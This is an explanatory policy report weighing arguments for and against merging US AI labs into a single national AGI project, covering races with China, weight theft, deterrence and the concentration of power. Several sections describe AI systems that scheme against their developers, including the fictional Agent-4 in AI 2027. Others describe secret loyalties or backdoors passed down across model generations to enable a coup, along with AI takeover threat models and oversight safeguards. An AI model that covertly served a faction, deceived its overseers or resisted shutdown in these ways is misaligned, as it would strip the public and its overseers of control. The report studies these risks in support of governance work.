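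China would have some advantages in such a contest. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, observe that AI now depends on enormous building projects, which China does well. It planned to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and each year it increases its electricity generation by about five times as much as America does. American export controls restrict its access to the best chips, but it can partly compensate by using more of the older ones.

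Even a project with a large lead might not use it to slow down. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, officials would struggle to defend a six-month pause. They would also have to know how far ahead they were. Aschenbrenner himself imagined leaders who receive ambiguous safety measurements and consider delaying the next training run by three months, then hear that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. Leaders in that position might not dare to pause.

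### Would one project keep its secrets?

Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in America. A researcher told them about a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, so outsiders cannot easily check it, but they also cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who passed AI secrets to Chinese companies. The national security professionals they interviewed considered it a very real possibility that when an American company gets close to superintelligence, China will copy its work, sabotage the company and have its own developers finish building the system. If so, America has no lead it can use until it improves security.

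A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a far more tempting target. If each of five companies faces one serious attempt a year to steal its model weights, and each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent. If the companies merge and government protection cuts the success rate to 10 percent, theft would be as likely as before if the project faced about 17 attempts a year.

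Most of the improvement in this example comes from better protection, which does not require a merger. If the government gave the same protection to the five separate companies, their combined risk would fall to 41 percent. A merged project would face a higher risk than that if it attracted more than five attempts.

Aschenbrenner would answer that companies could not achieve such protection alone. He thought staff would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and would have to work in secure government facilities. Forethought expects the government to be willing and able to supply or require strong security at several companies, though it admits that its researchers are not security experts. A government could impose Aschenbrenner's measures on five companies, but this would cost more than securing one project, and officials would have more sites to monitor.

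A merged project might also be harder to defend if it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, because it would have more employees who could be spies and more buildings that intruders could enter. It would still have to buy equipment, and American data centres depend on Chinese components that could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. Harris and Harris say moving this manufacturing to the United States would take years. They want the government to start building a secure data centre before anyone is sure it will need one, because nobody can add this kind of security at the end.

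Stronger defences would probably do more to stop criminals and small states than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. A merger might therefore reduce the spread of dangerous AI without giving the United States a dependable lead over its main rival.

### Five attempts at alignment, or one?

In a forum discussion of Forethought's note, one of its co-authors compared having five AGI projects, two of which have solved alignment, with having a single project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. The co-author thought the first was probably safer.

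Yudkowsky's argument about careless developers supports the opposite conclusion, since three of the five projects have failed. Much depends on whether a project that succeeds can protect people from the ones that fail. In this example, each project independently has a 40 percent chance of success. If any failure is fatal, having five projects instead of one lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 40 percent to 1 percent, because all five must succeed. If one success is enough, having five raises the chance to 92 percent.

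In about 91 percent of cases, some of the five projects succeed and others fail. Five projects are safer than one if the successful ones can prevent disaster in at least 43 percent of those cases. If each project had a 90 percent chance of success, the required figure would rise to 76 percent, because extra projects would mostly add chances to fail. People who are pessimistic about alignment therefore have a reason to want more attempts, unless they also expect a failure to kill everyone before anyone can respond.

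The co-author thought that a successful project could share its method, expose dangerous systems, and produce clear evidence that AI systems scheme, meaning that they secretly work against their developers. Every company would then look for the problem. And if one company built AGI safely and still made money, the others would have no excuse for not doing the same.

Another participant doubted that customers would reward the safer company, because proving that one AI was aligned and another was not might require an argument that fewer than 500 people could check. The co-author replied that many people would defer to those experts, and that customers had a selfish reason to care because an unaligned AI might steal from them. But both became less confident after several companies released models that lied to users and people kept using them. The co-author still thought two projects were probably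 better than one, and probably also better than six.

The answer may change as AI improves. The co-author believed that, with the AI of the time and of the next few years, one success would help more than one failure would hurt, but that this could reverse once an AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. That would be a reason to keep several projects for now and merge them later. However, Aschenbrenner wanted the government to step in early because it would need a couple of years to improve security and combine the laboratories. If it does take that long, a government that waited until a merger was clearly safer might start too late.

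Tegmark did not want one AGI project or five. He expected AGI to set off an intelligence explosion and thought nobody in a race would have time to learn how to control it. He called the race with China a "hopium war", driven by the false hope that the winner would control what it had built. He wanted the United States to develop AI tools for science, healthcare and defence instead.

Tegmark overstated the agreement among experts when he claimed that the world's leading experts agree that nobody can predict or control such a system. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which also opposes a race, describes experts as divided on how difficult control would be. But Tegmark's objection does not depend on experts being unanimous. A lead over China is worth little to a government that cannot control what it builds, and even Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence may prove uncontrollable.

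### Theft or attack

Besides competing with the project and stealing from it, China could try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Major powers can already threaten one another's AI projects with cyberattacks and other sabotage. If each expects the others to disrupt any bid for dominance, each has less reason to make one. Hendrycks and his coauthors contrast this with a national attempt to monopolize superintelligence and with a pivotal act such as melting all GPUs. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

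On this view, a national project would concentrate America's AI researchers and computers in the target its rivals most want to disable. Chinese projects would also be under threat, since Harris and Harris want the American project to help disrupt them.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons to avoid one. People who want to race assume that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But a government that understands this will regard a rival's project as a threat to its own survival. If it can steal the project's work, it will keep pace, and the leader will gain nothing by racing. Better security against theft might make war more likely, because a government that can't steal the work may attack while it still can.

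They consider three ways out of this dilemma:

- China might not have realized how important superintelligence is. But then, they argue, the United States has no reason to race.
- The United States might hide how close it was. They think this is unlikely, because rivals could observe the construction, the energy use and the movements of researchers.
- China might hold off because it expected to win. But that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

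The first reply is too quick, because a supporter could say that China is unaware now but will not stay that way, and that America should build up its lead in the meantime. This plan would depend on secrecy, and a project large enough to produce superintelligence might itself alert China.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not do enough damage. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But an attack would be more likely if a rival could see an intelligence explosion under way. The United States has risked nuclear war before, over missiles in Cuba. Companies in Taiwan also make many of the world's advanced chips, and China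 and the United States might fight over Taiwan anyway.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence, and wants to build one only if it expects the other to. This makes an agreement more stable than it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating no matter what the other does. The difficulty is persuading each government that the other is holding back.

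In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. But if inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5 percent, they would do better to hold back, even though the inspectors might still miss something. The example assumes that governments mainly want to survive. Leaders who wanted to dominate the world might build a superintelligence even if they were certain that China had stopped.

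### Is there a race to win?

Aschenbrenner admired Leo Szilard, the physicist who saw that an atomic bomb was possible years before officials took it seriously. Others see Szilard's story as a warning. He conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he feared what it could do. Six years later, he helped persuade President Roosevelt to start work on a bomb because he believed Germany would otherwise get one first.

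Germany was not seriously trying to build an atomic bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers told him that a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war. The American project continued at full speed for three more years. Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944, was the only scientist to resign because he had learned that there was no German bomb to deter.

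The same thing happened in the late 1950s, when American analysts thought the Soviet Union was about to have hundreds of long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg was one of them, and worked 70-hour weeks at the RAND Corporation because he believed he was helping to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, against about forty American ones. The government classified that estimate above top secret, so most people who had believed in the missile gap could not learn that they had been wrong.

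A secret AGI project could make the same mistake and have the same trouble correcting it. But two examples are not enough to show that races are usually imaginary. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four. It was also reasonable for scientists in 1939 to worry about Germany, where chemists had just discovered nuclear fission. A government should therefore find out what its rival is doing before it starts a crash programme, and keep checking afterwards.

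The evidence about China is disputed. Harris and Harris say the race "is already on", and cite Chinese investments in AI infrastructure worth about $250 billion after adjusting for local prices. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, and fear that American policy could change that. A country would need many of the same data centres for ordinary commercial AI, so China's spending on them is consistent with both views.

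### What the nuclear comparison hides

The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, since a country either has an atomic bomb or does not. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts this with AI, whose strategic value increases by degrees. If that remains true, a national project would never be finished and would have to keep its lead year after year. Aschenbrenner, however, expected AI to reach something like a threshold during an intelligence explosion, when a few months' lead could decide a war.

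He also used nuclear weapons to argue for government control. Nobody keeps those weapons in check by letting many private companies own them, and he thought only the government's chain of command had shown it could handle such power. But Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have tried to limit it, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. Copying the nuclear chain of command might therefore replace a handful of chief executives with one president. A single project would also concentrate power in other ways.

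Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving any one person so much responsibility, including the head of an AI company. She also sees a difference, because a nuclear weapon kills when a leader orders its use, while a company that releases an AI may cause harm only later, when other people misuse it. A chain of command can control what a government does with its own AI, but it would do little to prevent misuse of a model that millions of people could already use.

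Chessen and Martell think the United States should imitate the Apollo programme instead of the Manhattan Project. Both projects cost about 0.4 percent of national income a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military project with one purpose, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. Their AGI programme would pay for education, energy, safety research and kinds of AI that companies neglect, and would help schools, hospitals and small businesses use the results. They believe national strength depends mainly on how widely a country uses AI, and that secrecy would make the public suspicious and provoke China.

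Chessen and Martell's proposal makes most sense if AGI spreads through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage. If they are wrong, wider use of AGI in schools and hospitals would not protect a country whose rival had such a weapon. An open programme would also leave American companies racing each other, and Chessen and Martell accept that it would still have to guard its most advanced models. The name "Apollo" might not reassure China either, since the original Apollo programme was part of a race with the Soviet Union.

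### Is a national project coming anyway?

Aschenbrenner wrote that a national AGI project was inevitable but might not be a good one. He thought the federal government would obviously step in if a laboratory built a superintelligence tomorrow. On this view, arguing about whether to have a project wastes time that people could spend designing it well.

Forethought examines three reasons for thinking that AGI development will end up in one organization, and rejects them all:

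- **Cost.** Training may become so expensive that only one developer can afford it. But if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could share the market and both make a profit. American law also discourages monopolies.
- **A runaway leader.** The first project to automate AI research might leave all the others behind. But a government could prevent this by supervising the leader or making it sell cheap access to its models. It could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model that had used a tenth as much effective compute as its best one (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms).
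- **National security.** The government will want to be closely involved. But it can hire several companies as contractors or form partnerships with them.

The first two replies show that a single project is avoidable, which is all Forethought needs to show, but they do not show that it is unlikely. To supervise a runaway leader, the government would have to act quickly and understand what the leader was doing, and Aschenbrenner expected the government to be slow and clumsy.

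The third reply is stronger, and Aschenbrenner's own comparison to Boeing and Lockheed Martin supports it. Both work closely with the Defense Department but remain separate companies that compete for contracts. A government could be just as involved with several AI companies. Aschenbrenner gave good reasons to expect government involvement, but much weaker ones to expect the companies to merge.

Another critic compared AI with electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project to control it. Armed forces usually buy from an open industry and keep secret only the last few steps of making a weapon. A defender of Aschenbrenner replied that AI, unlike electricity, has a bottleneck. Training a frontier model takes a vast cluster of chips, while adapting the finished model to a particular task takes relatively little computing power, so someone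 who steals the weights avoids the step that needs the cluster. This explains why a government would want to guard the weights, but it could do that at several companies.

Someone else in that discussion thought the government might act too late. If it acted only when an AI could already do AI research, the necessary chips and knowledge might have spread so widely that seizing the leading laboratory would gain it a year at most.

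*Against Aschenbrenner* also argued that Aschenbrenner was too pessimistic about international cooperation and had not properly considered a pause. It warned that his story could be dangerous, because presenting a technology as a matter of national security has influenced governments before. If officials and engineers believe a national project is inevitable, they may stop looking for alternatives and so help bring it about.

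Forethought agrees with Aschenbrenner that if a single project is certain, people should start shaping it early. But if it is only possible, preparing for it has a downside, because a detailed plan makes a merger easier for any government to carry out, including one that ignores the plan's safeguards.

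## How would a single national project concentrate power?

Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's note on a single western project, think a project formed by merging the leading AI companies would hold far more power than the companies did. They call AGI development centralized when only one organization does pre-training, the first stage of building a model, because the government has either merged all the projects or closed all but the leading one. Several companies working under strict regulation would not count, even if a regulator had to approve every large training run.

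They expect a merger to concentrate power by removing rival developers, reducing everyone else's access to advanced AI, and tying the project closely to the president and the executive branch.

### No rivals to speak up

A single project would control the chips, researchers and money previously spread across several companies. It would also escape some of the pressures on those companies. If one of several AI companies rigged its models or abused its position, experts at its competitors could notice, and those competitors would have a commercial reason to publicize it. After a merger, most of those experts would work for the project. Competition also encourages companies to guarantee that their AI serves society, not just its makers, because customers who distrust one company can buy from another.

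Rival companies would also make a coup harder. If a faction inside one of three similar companies tried to use its AI to seize power, the police, the courts and the army could turn to the other two for systems of about the same quality. If the faction controlled the only project, its opponents would have nothing comparable.

### Less AI for everyone else

Competing companies try to sell better products sooner, to more people, at lower prices. A single project would have much less reason to do so. One reader of the note objected that the project would still want to sell its services, since a monopoly can charge high prices. A co-author replied that the project could earn that money by selling weaker models while keeping the best ones to strengthen its own position.

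Newspapers, opposition parties and foreign governments would have to watch the project with worse tools than the project had. People planning a coup could get expert advice on law, persuasion and military strategy that nobody outside the project could match.

Another critic thought this hardly mattered, because most abilities spread eventually and people could wait a few more years. Davidson and Hadshar answered that even a short period of extreme inequality makes totalitarianism more likely. They also want many people with different values to be able to experiment and influence one another, and they expect the long-term future to be worse if only a few can.

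Someone else compared AI with weapons of mass destruction, much as Aschenbrenner had. A co-author agreed that some technologies should not spread, but hoped that regulation and good security could contain these without limiting the number of projects or keeping safe technologies from the public.

### Only one president

Davidson and Hadshar expect the American government to work closely with AGI developers, however many there are. But the president and other officials have limited time. A single project would get all the attention that five companies would otherwise have to share. It would gain resources unrelated to AI, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

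In an ordinary coup, the plotters have to win over or defeat institutions that other people run. A project closely integrated with the executive branch would give people who already worked together control of the best AI and command of the armed forces. If they attempted a coup, they would have fewer institutions to overcome.

A single national project would also make it matter a great deal who is president, and supporters who trust one president with the project would still have to trust the next. One reader had been drafting an argument about a national project but stopped weighing its benefits after considering who would appoint its head. The reader expected President Trump to choose someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

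### Loyal to whom?

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The AI might slightly slant its advice in their favor, or it might have a backdoor that makes it behave differently when it receives a certain signal. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project could probably install a secret loyalty more easily, because fewer independent people would have the expertise to expose it.

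Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast, describe how a secret loyalty could lead to a coup:

1. A few people, perhaps an executive and some security staff, make the project's AIs secretly loyal to themselves.
2. Those AIs help to build the next generation and pass the loyalty on.
3. The government, the army and businesses come to rely on the new AIs, which seem to obey their official users.
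4. Once AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than the human army, the group uses them to take power.

The plotters would not need any soldier to agree. They might not even need to begin in secret. If the AIs had to follow the chief executive's orders, the chief executive could order them to make their successors secretly loyal. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think this would probably be legal. A president could also claim the right, as commander-in-chief, to command military AIs.

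A dictator who came to power this way could replace even his closest supporters with loyal AIs. Davidson and Hadshar add that if AI made the economy grow explosively, a coup in the United States could lead to a permanent dictatorship there and then to control of the world. By Davidson's definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it controls more than 99 percent of economic output and can keep that control indefinitely.

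Having several companies would not guarantee that a secret loyalty is caught, though. A rival can test a company's public models, but it normally can't inspect their weights or see the models the company keeps for internal use. Davidson and Hadshar also concede that fierce competition might help a chief executive justify skipping the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty. Their claim about detection rests on incentives, and they give no example of one AI company exposing such a scheme at another.

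### "Probably net bad"

Davidson and Hadshar mainly conclude that nobody knows whether centralizing would be good or bad, and that nobody should be very confident it would be good. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that it is "probably net bad, because of risks from power concentration". They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

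They lean against centralizing because they expect the extra concentration of power to be extreme and the benefits to be small. They doubt that a merger would do much to reduce the risk of AI takeover, given China's likely response and the option of regulating several companies instead. But they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. They accept that large enough dangers from AI takeover or the spread of deadly technology could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They doubt that those dangers are so large, but did not build a model to check.

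A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much could depend on that estimate. Suppose that centralizing would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by 5 percentage points, and that a dictatorship would be 0.8 times as bad as a takeover. The added risk of dictatorship is then as bad as 4 extra points of takeover risk. If the takeover risk starts at 10 percent, centralizing removes only 2 points, so it does more harm than good. If the takeover risk starts at 60 percent, centralizing removes 12 points and is clearly worthwhile.

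With these figures, the two sides balance when the risk of takeover is 20 percent. The next table shows how that percentage changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Centralizing is worthwhile if takeover risk is above |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A dictatorship is only 0.2 times as bad as a takeover | 5% |
| Dictatorship risk rises by 15 points | 60% |
| Takeover risk falls by only a twentieth | 80% |
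| Takeover risk does not fall at all | Never |

The calculation probably overstates the risk of centralizing when AI takeover is likely, because it always adds 5 percentage points of dictatorship risk, even though a higher chance of AI takeover leaves fewer cases in which a human could become dictator.

One critic thought that Davidson and Hadshar's whole argument depended on their low estimate of takeover risk. A co-author replied that centralizing might still be a mistake even if the risk were much higher, because a more intense race with China could make takeover more likely. Davidson and Hadshar therefore disagree with supporters of a merger about both how likely a takeover is and whether a merger would help prevent it.

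### MIRI's version of a national project

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon, and they also reject a national project. Their team at MIRI later drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt.

In their "US National Project" scenario, the American government takes more and more direct control of AI development, perhaps by merging the companies or by backing one of them. It tries to keep other countries from getting powerful AI and uses AI to automate AI research until it has a superintelligence. If the superintelligence is aligned, which they say would be miraculous, the government gains a decisive strategic advantage. It can then shut down competing projects and perhaps force other nations to accept an American-led order.

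Davidson and Hadshar worry mainly that a small group could use a central project to capture the American government. In Barnett and Scher's scenario, power would be dangerously concentrated even if no group did this, because the project would achieve its aim of making one country dominant over all the others.

Barnett and Scher rate this scenario and three others on four dangers. One is lock-in, by which they mean the world becoming stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

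| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgments that aren't based on probabilities. A national project's one advantage over private companies in these ratings is that fewer terrorists and other malicious users would get hold of dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high either way, so their view falls near the bottom of the break-even table, where a merger increases the risk of dictatorship and does little to reduce the risk of takeover.

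Barnett and Scher also list seven ways the project could fail, in roughly the order they might happen. In the first six, China overtakes the project, terrorists obtain its AI, a war starts, progress stalls, the AI escapes control, or the hoped-for military advantage fails to appear. An authoritarian power grab comes under the seventh, so a would-be dictator would have to avoid the first six. The seventh also covers the opposite failure, in which leaders have a superintelligence but don't use it because they fear abuses of power.

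However, they are not convinced by Davidson and Hadshar's case for several developers. They expect AI to cause enormous economic inequality even if several companies build it, and they point out that someone could still seize power by methods such as extortion, so they consider the net effect on the distribution of power unclear. They concede, though, that having many developers might make a power grab less likely, and they rate private companies better than a national project on lock-in.

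Barnett and Scher also mention the argument that a government may need to centralize AI development to keep control of society and its monopoly on violence. If a private company had AI that could defeat the army, an elected government would no longer be the strongest power in its own country. A national project would at least give that power to people whom voters can remove. Davidson and Hadshar fear that those people could use the project to prevent voters from removing them.

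### The fate of the world by committee

*AI 2027* shows what control of a national project might look like. In the story, a company called OpenBrain leads the race to superintelligence. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's own researchers suspect its best AI, Agent-4, of working against them. The White House fears both the AI and the company's growing power, so it sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee votes six to four to slow down, and researchers then find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 off. If two of the six had voted the other way, OpenBrain would not have slowed down, as happens in the story's other ending, where AI eventually kills everyone.

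A month later, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain. They have to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. Their leaders cooperate partly because they get a place in the new project, so the people best able to expose OpenBrain now help to run it. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark in a footnote that a merger would be a legal and political nightmare if the chief executives resisted, but that the government might win them over by including them.

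The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some members daydream about taking over the world, but none of them try, partly because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The project's newest AI also reasons in plain English that researchers can read, which makes a secret loyalty hard to hide. The committee then decides that all its members must approve any change to the AI's rules, and that all of them may read everyone's conversations with it. These rules protect the members from one another but give people outside the committee less protection.

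The 2028 presidential election exposes the weakness. The project's AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and committee members support different candidates. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because a member might otherwise blow the whistle. In September, the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President, the other candidate, describes the committee only as a group of experts.

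So the election is fair because enough members of one committee want it to be. They also fear how Congress, the courts and the public would react if they chose the winner themselves. But in another footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say Congress and the courts could not stop OpenBrain because both institutions are too slow, divided, deferential to the President and badly informed. If that is right, the committee's fear might not restrain it for long.

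A story cannot show how likely any of this is. *AI 2027* does not recommend this ending, but presents it as a best guess at how people could stay in control from such a bad starting point. Even this hopeful ending leaves humanity's future to a committee of at most twenty people. In a later post, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, called that arrangement less than desirable, and a reader asked what would happen if the committee's members fought each other for control. By July 2026 the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

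### Would power become concentrated anyway?

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a merger would add less to the concentration of power if one company would have come to dominate the others anyway. The critic who thought their argument depended on a low takeover risk also thought that several projects spread power only if more than one reaches AGI before any of them becomes especially powerful.

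The AI Futures Project also took the danger from private companies seriously. Assuming that humanity avoids an AI takeover, its members' guesses at the chance that a chief executive would use AI to become a dictator ranged from 2 to 20 percent. They thought the chance would be higher if they included groups of conspirators.

At the start of 2026, no American company dominated the field as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two strong rivals that are only one month behind. But in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. At that speed, a one-month lead equals about four years of ordinary progress, so even a close race could end with one company far ahead. If AI speeds up research much less, the companies might stay close, and keeping them separate would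 do more to spread power.

Even if one company pulled ahead, it would still have to deal with a government that had its own army, police and courts, at least until its AI outmatched them. A national project would have the government on its side from the beginning.

In one unusual case, a merger could spread power more widely. If separate American companies would otherwise get so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world, a merger might slow them down enough for China to keep up, so that neither country would dominate. Davidson and Hadshar mention this possibility but give it little weight, because it requires several things to happen together.

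Others accept that a merger would concentrate power but think it could still be worth it. The same critic did not want the head of the Defense Department, or any company, to control humanity's fate forever, but preferred control by almost any group of humans to a permanent loss of control to AI. A co-author replied that it is not obvious which would be worse, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. In the break-even calculation, they disagree about the figure of 0.8. If a dictatorship were instead 1.5 times as bad as a takeover, centralizing would be worthwhile only if the risk of takeover were above 37.5 percent.

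## Could safeguards stop a central project from abusing its power?

The project that worried Davidson and Hadshar would train the best models, decide who could use them and keep the profits. A comment on Forethought's note suggests dividing that work. A single body, the Pre-Training Project, would train the base models and test them for catastrophic dangers. It could do only the further training those two jobs required. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products around them, check that each product was safe for its particular use, and sell access to the public.

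Only the Pre-Training Project could increase the effective compute used in pre-training, so western companies could not race each other to train larger models, though the race with China would continue. The companies would still compete on price and quality. The project itself could not charge monopoly prices, bias the products towards its own interests, or spend its profits and its best AI on lobbying.

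The exception for further training is broad because it covers building AI agents that do AI research, and those agents could turn a modest lead into a decisive strategic advantage. The rules would forbid the project from using them for anything else, but agents that can redesign a training program can probably also find weaknesses in other people's software. If the project's internal models were six months ahead of the ones it released, nobody outside could match or test them.

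A secret loyalty in a base model might also survive the companies' changes and end up in all their products. But engineers at several companies would be examining the same model, and any of them could expose a fault. They could see more if they received the weights than if they had only a connection to the project's servers, and the comment does not specify which they would get. If they had only a connection, the project could cut off a company that asked awkward questions. The commenter thought more work was needed to find out whether this arrangement could reliably limit the project's power.

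### Safety features that mostly prevent accidents

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, drew on interviews with specialists to propose seven features for a project directly controlled by the US government. She took no position on whether the government should have such a project. She did not sort the features by the danger they address, so the last two columns of the table are this report's judgment.

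| Feature | What it would do | Main danger | Help against abuse by insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Makes staff report dangerous capabilities and lets them dissent anonymously | Accidents | Some, because whistleblowers could also report abuse |
| Emergency protocols | Let any technical employee halt a training run, and require evidence of safety before each new stage | Accidents | Little |
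| Board oversight | Gives technical experts a binding vote on larger training runs and on new permissions for the AI | Accidents | Some, if the abuse needs a new permission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Checks that staff follow the rules, and estimates the chance of catastrophe | Accidents | Some, because auditors might notice unauthorized use |
| Intelligence and scenario planning | Tracks foreign projects and prepares for crises, including stolen weights | Theft and foreign threats | Some, because one of the crises is an internal coup |
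| Verification project | Develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty | Foreign cheating | Little, unless someone turns the same tools on the project |
| Plan for automated research | Limits the AI's authority and how much it may speed up research | Accidents | Some, because a lead would grow more slowly |

The rules for pausing are the most detailed. An employee who suspected imminent danger could stop a training run through one designated colleague, who would avoid talking to the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff, and the Board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can stop it. A central project has an advantage here because it can set one threshold for pausing without fearing that a less careful American company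 will overtake it.

But a pause is meant to stop an AI that its developers don't trust, so it wouldn't prevent a would-be dictator from using one that works perfectly. Suppose officials told a safe, well-tested model to search for compromising material on opposition candidates. The Board could object if the model needed access to new databases, but otherwise the matter would probably be outside its authority. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the Board to technical safety as far as possible, partly because a Board that also decided how to use the AI would itself concentrate power. That is a sensible reason, but the limit leaves decisions about using the AI with the people most tempted to abuse it. She says concentration of power deserves serious consideration but is beyond the scope of her proposal.

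Her emergency reports would go to the project's leaders and the president. She models them on CRITIC, a government alert system that in its first year cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Alerting the president makes sense if an AI is escaping, but not if he is part of the plot being reported. Her plan for responding to an internal coup has the same weakness. It may call for an emergency shutdown or military intervention, which could defeat rogue engineers but not a group that already commanded the army.

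The Board could be more independent. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If approving a new stage of development took four votes out of five, the president's party could not approve it alone. This protects the public only if the president can't remove members because of how they vote. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a special inspector general as one way to audit the AGI project. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required.

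### Selling last year's model

Forethought's three measures against a runaway leader were outside supervision, cheap access to the leader's models, and compulsory sale of a model's weights once the leader's best model had used ten times as much effective compute as that model. Unlike Hastings-Woodhouse's features, these measures would work by making people outside the leading project stronger. Forethought designed them for a private company, but a government could apply them to a national project if it left some companies outside the project to buy the models. Forethought thinks good versions of these measures could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

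Under the weight-sale rule, rivals trail the leader by the time it takes effective compute to grow tenfold. That lag is a year if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and six months if it grows a hundredfold a year, because a hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases. In general, the lag in years is 1 ÷ log₁₀(*g*), where *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

Under this rule, when the leader progresses faster, its older models become available sooner, so its advantage in effective compute stays at a factor of ten. However, this assumes that buyers receive each model as soon as it becomes eligible. The next table shows what happens if contracts, security checks and installation take three months.

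| Growth in effective compute | Time for a tenfold increase | Rivals' actual lag | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 12 months | 15 months | 18 times |
| Hundredfold a year | 6 months | 9 months | 32 times |
| Tenfold a month | 1 month | 4 months | 10,000 times |

The last row is an extreme case in which AI does most of the work of improving AI. A delay that hardly matters at today's pace of progress would then defeat the purpose of the rule, so the sale would have to be almost automatic.

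Even an instant sale might leave rivals too far behind. If AI improved tenfold every month, the leader would gain as much in a one-month lead as it once did in a year. Its AIs could spend that month designing weapons or breaking into military networks. Rivals could probably defend themselves if the last tenfold increase had only made the AI slightly better at everything. But if that increase had given the AI the ability to disable an army's communications, the leader might need only a few days.

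The leader could also get around the rule by choosing how much to improve each model. If each new model used nine times as much effective compute as the one before, the previous model would be just too good for compulsory sale. Rivals could buy only the one before that, which used 81 times less than the best. A regulator could close this loophole by requiring regular sales, but it would still need to check the leader's figures, because effective compute depends on how good the leader's algorithms are, which the leader knows best.

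Rivals would also need chips to run the models they bought. Pilz, Heim and Brown found that cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of ability, but that those who spend heavily on computing may keep their advantage by reaching each new level first. If a national project had ten times as many chips as a buyer, it could run about ten times as many copies of the same model. A rule requiring the project to share its models but not its chips would therefore still leave it far stronger.

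### Sharing a model without losing it

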